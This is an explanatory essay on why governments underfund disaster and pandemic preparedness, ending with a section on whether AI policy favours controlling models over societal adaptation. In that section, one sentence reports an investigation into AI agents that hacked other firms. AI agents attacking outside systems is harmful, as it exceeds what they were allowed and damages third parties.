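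*Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, 2019) uses every federal disaster declaration between 1989 and 2014 to study how members of the US Congress behaved after a hurricane hit their districts. These members were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation in the following year, and the change lasted. It was associated with a loss of support at later elections, which is the opposite of what we would expect if politicians favoured emission cuts because voters reward visible control.

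Most of the members who changed faced less political risk because they held safe seats, had long experience or already had strong environmental records. Gagliarducci and colleagues found no sign that lobbying or vote-trading drove the change, and concluded that the hurricanes changed these politicians' beliefs. Members in close races may have changed their beliefs too but not acted on them, because the bills had short-run costs and long-run benefits.

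The bills covered environmental regulation in general, so some may have had little to do with emissions. The association with lost votes does not prove that voters were punishing the bills, though that is the natural reading. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visible rule is an easy way to please voters. A rule on emissions also has visible costs, such as higher petrol prices, while its benefits, such as slightly weaker hurricanes, come decades later. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending won American presidents no extra votes. On this evidence, members of Congress who support control at the source may lose votes.

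Subsidies for clean energy may be more popular than rules because they give people something directly. In 2024, an American household could claim a tax credit of up to $2,000 a year for installing a heat pump. The credit resembles the relief cheques that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. If subsidies also win votes, elected governments may favour clean energy because voters like receiving the money.

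## Why does pandemic funding rise after outbreaks and fall between them?

Public health experts often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of "panic and neglect". A frightening outbreak brings a rush of money, and once it ends, governments let funding run down until the next one. This cycle is a useful test of the visibility argument because the danger is easy to see during an outbreak and harder to see afterward.

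### American money since 2001

Before 2001, separate American teams dealt with outbreaks, toxic spills and hurricanes, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax deaths that followed changed this. In January 2002, President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill that set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories hired staff and bought equipment, but their surge in spending was brief, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of these laboratories.

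The main regular programme is a set of grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, to state and local health departments for laboratory tests, surveillance and emergency planning. The grants fell from $940 million in fiscal year 2002 to $660 million about 15 years later, according to Homeland Security Today's *Majority of States Score 6 or Lower on Indicators*. They have since risen to $735 million in 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). By 2022 CDC's preparedness spending was about a fifth lower than in 2002 before adjusting for inflation, and about half lower after adjusting (PR Newswire's *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health*).

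Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* that a smaller programme for hospitals shrank steadily from 2003 to 2018. The two programmes together awarded $916 million in 2013 (HHS, *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, 2013) and almost $900 million in 2024 (GAO, *Public Health Preparedness*, 2026).

While the regular grants shrank or stood still, Congress voted large sums for each new outbreak. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026):

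| Outbreak | Emergency money spent or handed out by CDC |
|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $2.0 billion |
| Ebola, 2014–15 | $1.8 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $0.4 billion |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | $25.2 billion, plus over $40 billion in grants from other health accounts |

In 2018 Congress tried to break the pattern by creating a reserve fund for infectious disease emergencies. The health department had been unable to draw on federal disaster relief for H1N1, Ebola or Zika, and an older public health emergency fund now holds just $56,508. Payments into the new reserve, in millions of dollars, look like the cycle in miniature:

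| Fiscal year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 50 | 85 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Emergency laws | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

But the reserve still held $541 million in March 2026, so small payments don't prove neglect. Congress may have seen no need to add more. The balance would cover another Zika package but less than a third of another Ebola package.

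One-off funding makes it hard to keep trained staff. In 2021 Congress included about $3.5 billion for the public health workforce and data systems in a COVID-19 relief law. CDC combined it with regular funds in a $5 billion programme for 107 health departments. The programme ends in November 2027, and a department that used this money to hire an epidemiologist will need another source of funding to keep them.

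In March 2025 the health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of COVID-era funding, most of it for surveillance and laboratories, although courts blocked this in the states that sued (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, *Ready or Not*, 2026). Congress rejected a proposal to halve CDC's budget for 2026, but by May 2026 the agency had about 28% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The group campaigns for more public health spending, but its staffing figure illustrates how an agency can lose capacity even when its budget is stable.

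Emergency money accounts for most of the swings in pandemic funding, while CDC's core budget follows the cycle only loosely. The core budget stayed mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose by 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, and has hardly changed since. The total increase of about 21% in five years roughly matched the rise in American prices, so inflation has cancelled the lasting increase in cash that COVID-19 brought.

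### Money and agreements between countries

International spending looks steadier. *Follow the money* counted over $165 billion of international finance for preparedness and basic health capacity from 2016 to 2022, or about $24 billion a year, and found that donors paid it out consistently. About half of it, or $12 billion a year, matched the World Health Organization's checklist of capabilities for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. That is close to the $10 billion that Fan, Kim and colleagues give for preparedness in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*. The data stop in 2022, too early to show whether donors lost interest after COVID-19.

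The G20's High Level Independent Panel, a group of experts who advise the largest economies, thinks the total is far too low. In its first report, it called for at least $34 billion a year in extra public money. In November 2025 it asked for $15 billion a year to counter regional and global threats. It also asked every country to spend 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP on its own preparedness, and rich countries to devote 0.5% to 1% of their security and defence budgets to biological threats. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up to strengthen surveillance and laboratories in poorer countries, had awarded a total of $885 million in grants.

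Agreements have moved slowly too. The WHO's member states passed the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in 2025. Its central bargain is that countries share samples of dangerous pathogens, and in return vaccine makers sell part of their output cheaply to poorer countries. In January 2026 governments were still negotiating the details, so the agreement was not ready for signature. The United States, the WHO's largest funder, had meanwhile left the organisation.

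### What advance vaccine capacity is worth

The world took about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine to immunise 70% of its people. Most of the delay came from scaling up production after approval. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate the value of building the factories beforehand.

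They start with the chance of a pandemic. Measuring intensity *i* as deaths per thousand people a year, and using records of epidemics since 1600, they get:

annual chance of intensity *i* or worse = 0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (*i* − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

The 0.35 is the share of the latest 20 years in the data that had an epidemic. The 0.38 is the chance that an epidemic exceeds the smallest size in the records, and the bracket gives the proportion of those that reach intensity *i*. COVID-19 killed about 0.32 people per thousand a year. At that intensity, the bracket is about 41 and the annual chance is just under 1%, or one such pandemic in about 105 years. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cites a higher estimate of at least one every 50 years.

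Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimate that pandemics cause an average of $712 billion in damage a year. Deaths account for $519 billion of this, at $1.3 million per life. The rest is lost output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close.

The programme they propose costs $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. It buys capacity for 24 billion vaccine courses a year, about three for every person alive, because nobody knows in advance which vaccines will work. They assume that 30% of the capacity would suit a successful vaccine at once, that 40% could switch to one after two to six months, and that the rest would be useless. The extra factories would get 70% of the world vaccinated about seven months earlier than if governments waited. All figures below are in billions of dollars at present value, and they stop at the end of the next pandemic at least half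 as severe as COVID-19:

| | Build in advance | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Harm avoided | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The cost can be below $60 billion because renting the factories to drug companies between pandemics would recover 70% of the expense. If nobody rented them, the extra cost would be about $140 billion under the formula, and building in advance would still produce a net gain of about $400 billion.

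A programme with $30 billion up front gains $303 billion compared with waiting, the $60 billion version gains $504 billion, and a $113 billion version gains $705 billion. The second $30 billion therefore adds about $200 billion, and the next $53 billion adds about the same. Returns per dollar fall as the programme grows, but the added spending still earns several times its cost.

The United States would gain an estimated $61 billion, or $183 per person, from building vaccine capacity even if it acted alone, so free-riding doesn't justify holding back. Other countries would benefit too, because the United States would compete less for scarce supplies during a pandemic. Yet by 2022 manufacturers were reportedly closing some of the mRNA vaccine capacity they had built for COVID-19.

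### The case against

REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, disputes almost every step of this argument. In *Closing the Deal*, von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) examine the G20 panel's 2025 report, which relies on the $712 billion estimate. The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation known for opposing COVID-19 restrictions, funded them, but several of their criticisms are strong.

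They doubt that outbreaks are becoming more common. Scientists in the 1960s lacked the genetic tests that can now tell a new virus from an ordinary fever, so part of the recorded rise must come from better detection. In one data set the panel cites, 72 outbreaks between 1963 and 2019 killed 17,232 people, nearly all from Ebola and Marburg virus. This weakens the panel's claim of rising risk but not the vaccine estimate, which assumes that the recent, historically low rate will continue.

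REPPARE also calculates that epidemics killed an average of 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, scaled to today's population, compared with over 600,000 a year for malaria and 1.2 million for tuberculosis. Spreading COVID-19's 7.5 million reported deaths over 50 years would add 150,000 a year, or 250,000 using modellers' estimate of 12.5 million deaths. With rare disasters, most of the expected harm comes from the few worst events, so an average over a period without one will be too low.

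REPPARE's criticism of the economic losses is better founded. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan predicted lost output by fitting a line through five past epidemics. The line gives a loss of about 4.7% of world output a year for the 1918 influenza, when the actual loss was 2.0%, and about 1.2% for COVID-19, when the actual loss was 3.6%. REPPARE blames lockdowns for most of the COVID-19 loss and objects to treating them as unavoidable. But roughly $455 billion of the $539 billion benefit from advance capacity is in lives saved, so this objection affects only a small part of the result.

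REPPARE also argues that the value of a life should depend on age, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people in rich countries. Its weakest claim is its doubt that vaccines reduced deaths much. It points out that the original trials didn't show fewer deaths from all causes, but too few people died in those trials to settle the question.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan tested how wrong each assumption would have to be for waiting to become the better choice. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they assume, or vaccines would have to avert 3% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. But they changed one assumption at a time, and REPPARE rejects several at once. If severe pandemics are half as likely, lost output and schooling don't count, each life is worth a third as much and vaccines work half as well, the extra benefit falls to a little under $50 billion, while the extra cost is a little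 over $40 billion. A sceptic therefore has to be right about nearly everything for the programme to be a bad investment, though that position isn't absurd.

REPPARE's best argument is about what else the money could buy. Aid for basic health care has fallen by nearly 15%, or over $1 billion a year, since 2019, while aid for pandemic preparedness has grown. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but a poor country can't spend the same dollar on both. By Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's own test, their programme stops being worthwhile if each dollar spent on it displaces more than about $15 of benefits elsewhere. If a life is valued at $1.3 million, anything that saves one for less than about $85,000 produces more than $15 of benefits per dollar. Bed nets and childhood vaccines in poor countries cost far less per life saved.

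That is a good reason not to pay for pandemic vaccine factories out of malaria budgets. It is a much weaker reason for the United States not to build them, since it would benefit and has few other ways to save American lives so cheaply. The evidence that rich countries underfund advance vaccine capacity at the margin is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a model. The G20 panel's larger requests have less support. Its first report projected a return of 300 to 1, and REPPARE objects that this assumes preparedness can prevent nearly all the economic damage of a pandemic.

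### Visibility, attention or budget pressure?

Voters can hardly tell whether their state is ready for an outbreak, and the government may not know either. GAO found that the two main federal programmes don't adequately track whether states can respond effectively, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026). But because readiness is hard to judge every year, its low visibility could explain why funding is always low, but not, on its own, why funding jumped in 2002 and fell afterwards.

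Attention changes from year to year, but in the model above the chance of a COVID-sized pandemic is about 1% every year, however recent the last one was. Preparedness spending should therefore be fairly steady. If it peaks after disasters, voters and politicians are probably judging the risk by what they remember. Similarly, New Orleans residents soon stopped ranking flood protection among their top concerns after Katrina. The preparedness paradox may make people forget faster after an outbreak that governments contain.

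Budget pressure alone explains some of the low points. Between 2011 and 2026, CDC's core funding was lowest in fiscal year 2013, when automatic spending cuts hit much of the federal government. Those cuts didn't single out programmes that voters can't see.

The peaks in funding are partly sensible. Most of the COVID-19 money paid for tests, vaccinations and contact tracing, which even a perfectly far-sighted government would not buy on that scale in a quiet year. To find a bias, researchers would have to exclude this response money and track preparedness funding alone. Fading attention and budget pressure are enough to explain the American figures. To show that visibility also matters, researchers would need evidence that programmes the public can easily judge, such as a well-known stockpile, kept their funding between outbreaks better than equally useful programmes that are harder to judge.

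Memories of a pandemic may also weaken support for preparedness. The American and Argentine governments both cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 as a reason for leaving the organisation. Lockdowns and school closures were among the most visible things governments did in the pandemic, and many voters hated them. If that anger has spread to preparedness in general, reminding people of COVID-19 could make preparedness harder to fund.

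## What besides visibility keeps adaptation short of money?

Visibility is one of several possible explanations for why governments underfund adaptation. Clean energy attracts investors because it earns revenue, and fading attention and budget pressure can account for much of the swing in American pandemic funding. Other explanations concern what people expect from the government after a disaster, which government pays, how budgets treat emergencies, who lobbies, and whether voters believe long-term promises. Several of these predict the same spending pattern as visibility, so the most important evidence is whatever can distinguish between them.

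### People who expect rescue

Economists use the term *charity hazard* when people or local governments protect themselves less because they expect relief. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage, so a fair insurance premium would be $1,000 a year. If the government would pay an uninsured owner $60,000 after a flood, the policy adds only $40,000 of protection, worth $400 a year on average, but still costs $1,000.

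Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, describe disaster aid as insurance without a premium. In their model, a cautious household buys full cover if it expects little aid, but is better off buying none once expected aid passes a certain level. As customers drop out, some insurers leave the market and the rest raise their prices, which drives away more customers. However, most of the studies they reviewed had found no such effect.

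Later research has found a link between expecting aid and taking less protection, mainly for insurance. Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2017), in *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid*, analysed 6,100 survey responses from German homeowners. In flood-prone areas, homeowners who expected help from the state or charities were about 9 percentage points less likely to report having flood insurance. Elsewhere there was no reliable link. Only 7.5% of the responses came from flood-prone areas, so the result depends on a few hundred responses. Andor and colleagues present it as a correlation.

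Homeowners who expected aid were also about 5 percentage points *more* likely to have taken physical precautions, such as fitting a valve that stops the sewer from flooding the basement. The aid rules probably explain the difference. German flood aid often goes only to uninsured households, so buying insurance can forfeit the aid, while fitting a valve doesn't.

Habit seems to matter more than expected aid. In the parts of Germany where flood insurance was compulsory or standard until the early 1990s, homeowners were still about 17 percentage points more likely to have it about 20 years later.

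In American studies, the measured effect of expected aid on insurance depends on how researchers account for risk. People in the most dangerous places have good reason both to insure and to expect aid, so a simple comparison can make expecting aid seem to encourage insurance. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) reanalysed a survey of Gulf Coast property owners that had produced this result. It used each area's history of federal aid and its political representation to isolate differences in expectations unrelated to the household's own risk. With this method, people who expected grants for home repairs were 25% to 42% less likely to hold a flood policy. The method assumes that an area's aid history affects insurance only through expectations, which is doubtful because places with a lot of past aid have usually had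 a lot of storms.

Studies of actual payments find smaller effects. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) found that grants to households cut the average amount of cover by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%, the following year. The grants didn't change how many people had a policy, and cheap government loans had no systematic effect. But the United States requires people who receive these grants to buy insurance, which hides any tendency to drop it. According to *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, making grants available raises the number of policies by 5% because of this requirement. Aid for clean-up and public works carries no such rule for households, and Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that it reduces the share of a county's households with flood insurance. Landry and colleagues report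 the reduction as 0.15% for each 1% of extra aid.

The only randomised trial found no evidence that aid discourages people from buying insurance. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) studied Mongolian herding households, some of which received about $240 each from an aid group during the harsh winter of 2020–21. The trial found no drop in the recipients' purchases of livestock insurance for the next winter, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 2 percentage points. But only 7% to 20% of herders in the area bought this insurance in any given year, so even a fall that small could be a sizeable share of buyers. Aid agencies had also helped Mongolian herders in each of the previous three winters, so the households that received nothing this time may have expected future aid just as much.

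Charity hazard also requires people to count on aid, and many don't. In *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance*, Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues (2025) found that households expected little flood aid until they were told how much past victims had received.

There is moderate evidence that relief discourages people from buying flood insurance, an effect called charity hazard, though its size varies a lot with the aid rules. If households protect themselves too little, the government has more reason to build flood defences, because it will end up paying for the damage. Charity hazard can therefore explain low public spending on preparedness only if governments themselves expect a rescue.

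### The town decides and the nation pays

Cigler points out in *U.S. Floods* that local governments in the United States control land use and building codes, while the national government bears most of the cost of floods. State and local governments normally pay 25% of the cost of repairing public property after a declared disaster, but the national government often waives that share after major events, according to *Incentivizing Local Governments to Manage Disaster Risk More Effectively*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

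Suppose a town could spend $1 million on a larger culvert that would save $3 million in road repairs. If the town pays a quarter of the repair bill, it saves only $750,000, so it loses money on the culvert. It comes out ahead only when each dollar spent saves more than $4 in repairs. If it expects its share of the bill to be waived, it has no financial reason to build. A national grant for three-quarters of the culvert would restore the incentive, because the town would then spend $250,000 to save $750,000.

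The best measurement of this kind of incentive comes from wildfire. Federal agencies spent about $43 billion fighting fires between 1985 and 2017, and a large share of firefighting money goes to protecting private homes near public land, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs*. In *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, Baylis and Boomhower (2023) estimated how much more agencies spend on a fire when homes are nearby, and used this to calculate what free protection is worth to each house over time. In some places it exceeds 20% of the house's value, and it rises with the fire hazard, so the most dangerous sites get the largest subsidy. On a $500,000 house, that is more than $100,000 that neither the owner nor the town has to consider when deciding where to build.

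People keep moving to places at risk of disaster. Henkel, Kwon and Magontier note that the population of counties struck by major hurricanes grew by 27.4% between 2000 and 2020, compared with 14.9% for the coastal population of the continental United States. Warm weather and jobs could produce the same gap, so it is weak evidence that disaster relief is the cause.

National governments, like towns, can underprepare for disasters when they expect outside help. *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, a World Bank working paper, used deaths from disasters between 1980 and 2002 as an indirect measure of how well countries had prepared. Dependence on foreign aid appeared to weaken preparation for storms, but the evidence for floods and earthquakes was mixed. Deaths are a rough measure, since they also depend on how severe the disaster was and how poor its victims were.

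Even when others cover the repair costs, a town still has reasons to prepare, because its residents lose their homes and sometimes their lives. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, describes a "local government paradox" in which local officials give too little attention to reducing vulnerability even though their own citizens suffer most. If split costs were the only obstacle, those citizens would demand better protection, so there must be another.

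The split also does not explain neglect at the national level. A government that pays for the damage has reason to prevent it, yet the US federal government has spent far more on relief than on preparedness. It may have doubted that spending on preparedness would help. Burby also describes a "safe development paradox", in which federal efforts to make hazardous areas safer attracted more building and so raised the potential losses. That would fit Davlasheridze's finding that counties with more spending on dams and levees suffered higher hurricane losses.

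### Emergency money and other people's money

Relief and preparedness often face different budget rules. The US Congress can label money as emergency spending, which exempts that money from the limits on the ordinary budget. Building a levee has to compete with schools and roads for money under those limits, but money to repair the levee after it fails can be added on top.

Two patterns in American spending fit this explanation. Emergency laws supplied most of the money paid into the reserve for infectious disease outbreaks, and most of FEMA's mitigation grants in the 2010s came through programmes that open only after a disaster. Preparedness gets fairly good funding when it is included in relief spending. But fading attention would produce the same patterns, because emergency laws pass when people are worried.

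Government accounts can also hide the savings from preparedness. A government that expects to spend $1 billion a year on recovery, but records the cost only when a disaster happens, will see a flood wall as pure expense. If it set money aside for recovery in advance, the accounts would show that the wall reduced the amount needed. The Productivity Commission's *Natural disaster funding*, an official Australian inquiry, recommended changing the budget treatment of recovery costs and making some provision for them. It found that national funding was heavily weighted towards recovery, which weakened the incentive to reduce risk, so it also recommended that the states bear more of the recovery costs.

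Regulating emissions costs the treasury less than building defences against their effects. If a government limits a power station's emissions, the company and its customers pay for the cuts, and the state pays only for inspectors. A sea wall has to be funded through taxes or borrowing. This could lead a government to favour control at the source even if voters found both policies equally easy to judge.

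The off-budget argument explains the climate figures poorly, however, because the recorded public money spent at home also goes overwhelmingly to emission cuts. Whether a measure stays off the budget also depends on the instrument a government uses, not on whether the measure is control or adaptation. A building code that raises new houses above flood level is adaptation, and builders and buyers pay for it. If governments chose measures mainly by their cost to the treasury, they would neglect flood walls but adopt strict building codes and compulsory flood insurance.

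### Who lobbies

Germany considered compulsory flood insurance but did not introduce it. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann examined the groups involved to explain why such reforms fail. Citizens would gain from having a legal right to compensation instead of a politician's promise, but the existing system costs each taxpayer little, and nobody organises taxpayers. The subject gets attention only after a flood, when the victims have the most influence and would see a premium as one more burden.

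Politicians can hand out disaster relief in public, but they would get the blame for an insurance premium that looks like a tax. Officials who run a disaster fund may resist a reform that could close their agency. Insurers are well organised and generally favour reform, but they want the state to cover the largest losses. In Germany, insurers and the state disagreed over how much the state should guarantee.

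Here an organised lobby wanted adaptation and still didn't get it, so a missing lobby can't be the only obstacle. The analysis also argues from incentives, doesn't measure influence, and concerns insurance. Public works have their own lobby, because construction companies gain from a new sea wall whether or not a storm ever hits it. No company earns money from the flood that a zoning rule prevents. The explanation therefore predicts that governments will neglect preparedness that needs no large contract, such as planning, zoning and warnings.

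### Impatience or distrust

Impatience or distrust might lead a voter to oppose a flood wall that would take ten years to finish. An impatient voter cares less about benefits that arrive late, even if they are certain, so the remedy is to deliver benefits sooner. A distrustful voter would happily wait but doubts that the next government will finish the wall or keep it in repair, which calls for a commitment that later politicians can't easily undo.

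Distrust of government has some basis. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann warn that politicians can move a disaster fund's reserves to other parts of the budget. The evidence that impatience holds back adaptation funding is weak. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, patience made only a small difference to how people divided a budget, though it made a clearer difference to their support for a dam.

Referendums come closer to testing distrust, because a measure such as California's 2006 flood-defence bond commits the money to a stated purpose. Preparedness measures pass about as often as other ballot measures, which suggests that voters will fund preparedness when the money is committed to it. But the ballot also tells voters what the money is for, so visibility could also explain the result. A better test would offer people the same flood wall on the same schedule and vary only how firmly the law protects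 its funding.

### New walls and old ones

If visibility drives spending, governments will build sea walls and then neglect them, because people can see a new wall more easily than they can judge the condition of an old one. But neglected maintenance would be weak evidence for this explanation, because most rival explanations also predict it. Governments often borrow to build but pay for upkeep out of each year's revenue. A national grant may cover construction and leave the town to maintain the wall. Contractors earn more from building a wall than from maintaining one, and distrustful voters may prefer a finished wall to a promise of maintenance.

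The short-lived growth of American public health laboratories after the 2001 attacks looks similar, but it can't tell us which explanation is right either.

A better test would compare two kinds of maintenance that a city pays for from the same budget, such as filling potholes, which drivers notice daily, and clearing storm drains. If clearing drains gets less money than equally valuable pothole repairs, visibility is a likely cause. If the city neglects both in favour of new roads, budget rules or contractors are more likely causes.

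### Telling the explanations apart

Election timing is another way to tell these explanations apart. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann cite a 2003 study by Garrett and Sobel, who found that FEMA spent about $140 million more on disasters in election years than in other years. A wish to please voters would explain this pattern better than charity hazard or split responsibility, which give no reason for it. But voters may like relief for the money rather than for its visibility.

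| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Publishing a safety grade for every sea wall raises spending on upkeep, with payer and budget unchanged | Suggestive, mostly from experiments on attention |
| Charity hazard | People cut back on the protection that would cost them their aid, and keep the rest | Moderate for insurance; weak as a reason for low public spending |
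| Split responsibility | Towns prepare more when their share of repair costs rises, even if voters never hear of the change | Strong that the incentive exists; weaker on how much preparedness it prevents |
| Emergency budget rules | Preparedness gains money when recovery costs count in the budget beforehand, even in years without disasters | Fits American grants, but so does fading attention |
| Off-budget regulation | Governments adopt strict building codes while neglecting flood walls | Weak; most recorded public climate money at home goes to emission cuts |
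| Missing lobby | Obscure projects with large contracts get money, and popular measures without contracts don't | Mostly argument |
| Distrust of long-term promises | Support rises when a law protects the funding, though the benefits come no sooner | Fits the referendums, but so does visibility |

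## Is AI policy tilted towards controlling models?

Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work on the risks of more advanced AI focused mainly on the models. This was a judgement, not a measurement, and they were arguing for more of the work they described as scarce. By late 2026 the claim can be checked against laws, offices and grants, but the figures for these are patchy and support it only in part.

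### Controls on models

The EU has the strongest legal controls. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies with the most advanced models have extra duties related to large-scale harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

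The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers this (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk 2026, *Global Rules After the Midterms*).

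The EU AI Office is small for this job. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official puts its staff at 145, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

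Britain's main AI safety body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models and funds research but is not a regulator. It began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The United States relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported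 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The White House was considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. It was still unpublished on 9 September, when campaigners asked the president to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

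The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

### Measures outside the models

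The clearest new law on the adaptation side concerns AI-generated content. Since August, the EU has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity to label it. AI companies must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, so that platforms and researchers can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do this.

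Labels may not reduce much harm. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher, told Soares that AI messages can persuade people who know an AI wrote them. The labelling duties also don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and they are lighter for deepfakes that are obviously satire. Somebody else can repost the satire where it no longer looks like satire.

It isn't clear whether marking content counts as adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues list content provenance, meaning a record of where a file came from, as a defence against election manipulation. But they also list watermarks and provenance tags among the safeguards a company can build into a model's release, which they class as control. The EU rules require AI companies to mark content and publishers to label it, so the same law could be counted as either control or adaptation.

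Britain's AISI has funded adaptation directly. Its Systemic Safety Grants programme aims to make society more resilient as AI spreads into financial markets, healthcare and energy grids (UK AISI, *Grants*). The institute chose 20 projects, worth about £4 million in total (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as examples of the risks.

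Biosecurity screening is harder to classify as AI spending because it also protects against attackers who don't use AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it denies attackers material they need, even if an AI model has helped them. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

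Support for displaced workers is a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive compensation that exceeds their old pay. Most spending on displaced workers goes through ordinary unemployment benefits and training schemes, which don't record whether AI caused a job loss.

Private money may outweigh all of these programmes. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, announced that it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. If even 1% went to resilience, that would be $250 million, far more than the British grants. But the Foundation's plans for resilience were mostly technical, and some of the work could be on models.

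AI companies also help defenders directly. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model after revelations about the model worried members of the European Parliament. Giving defenders access to a model before everyone else is both a way to control its diffusion and a form of adaptation.

### What the figures add up to

These are the most comparable figures:

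| | Side | Size |
|---|---|---|
| British grants for alignment research, 2026 | Models | £27 million, 60 projects |
| British systemic safety grants | Society | About £4 million, 20 projects |
| EU AI Office safety and compliance teams | Mostly models | 72 of 145 staff |
| EU AI Office budget | Mostly models | €46.5 million |
| OpenAI Foundation pledge | Partly society | $25 billion, shared with health |

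The British grants are the only like-for-like comparison, since one institute awarded both. The grants for alignment research, which acts on the models to try to make them do what people intend, were worth nearly seven times as much as the systemic grants. But according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also gave support. Without OpenAI's share, the ratio is still more than five to one. The systemic grants were also AISI's first scheme, and the institute planned larger awards later, so the gap may partly reflect which programme grew first.

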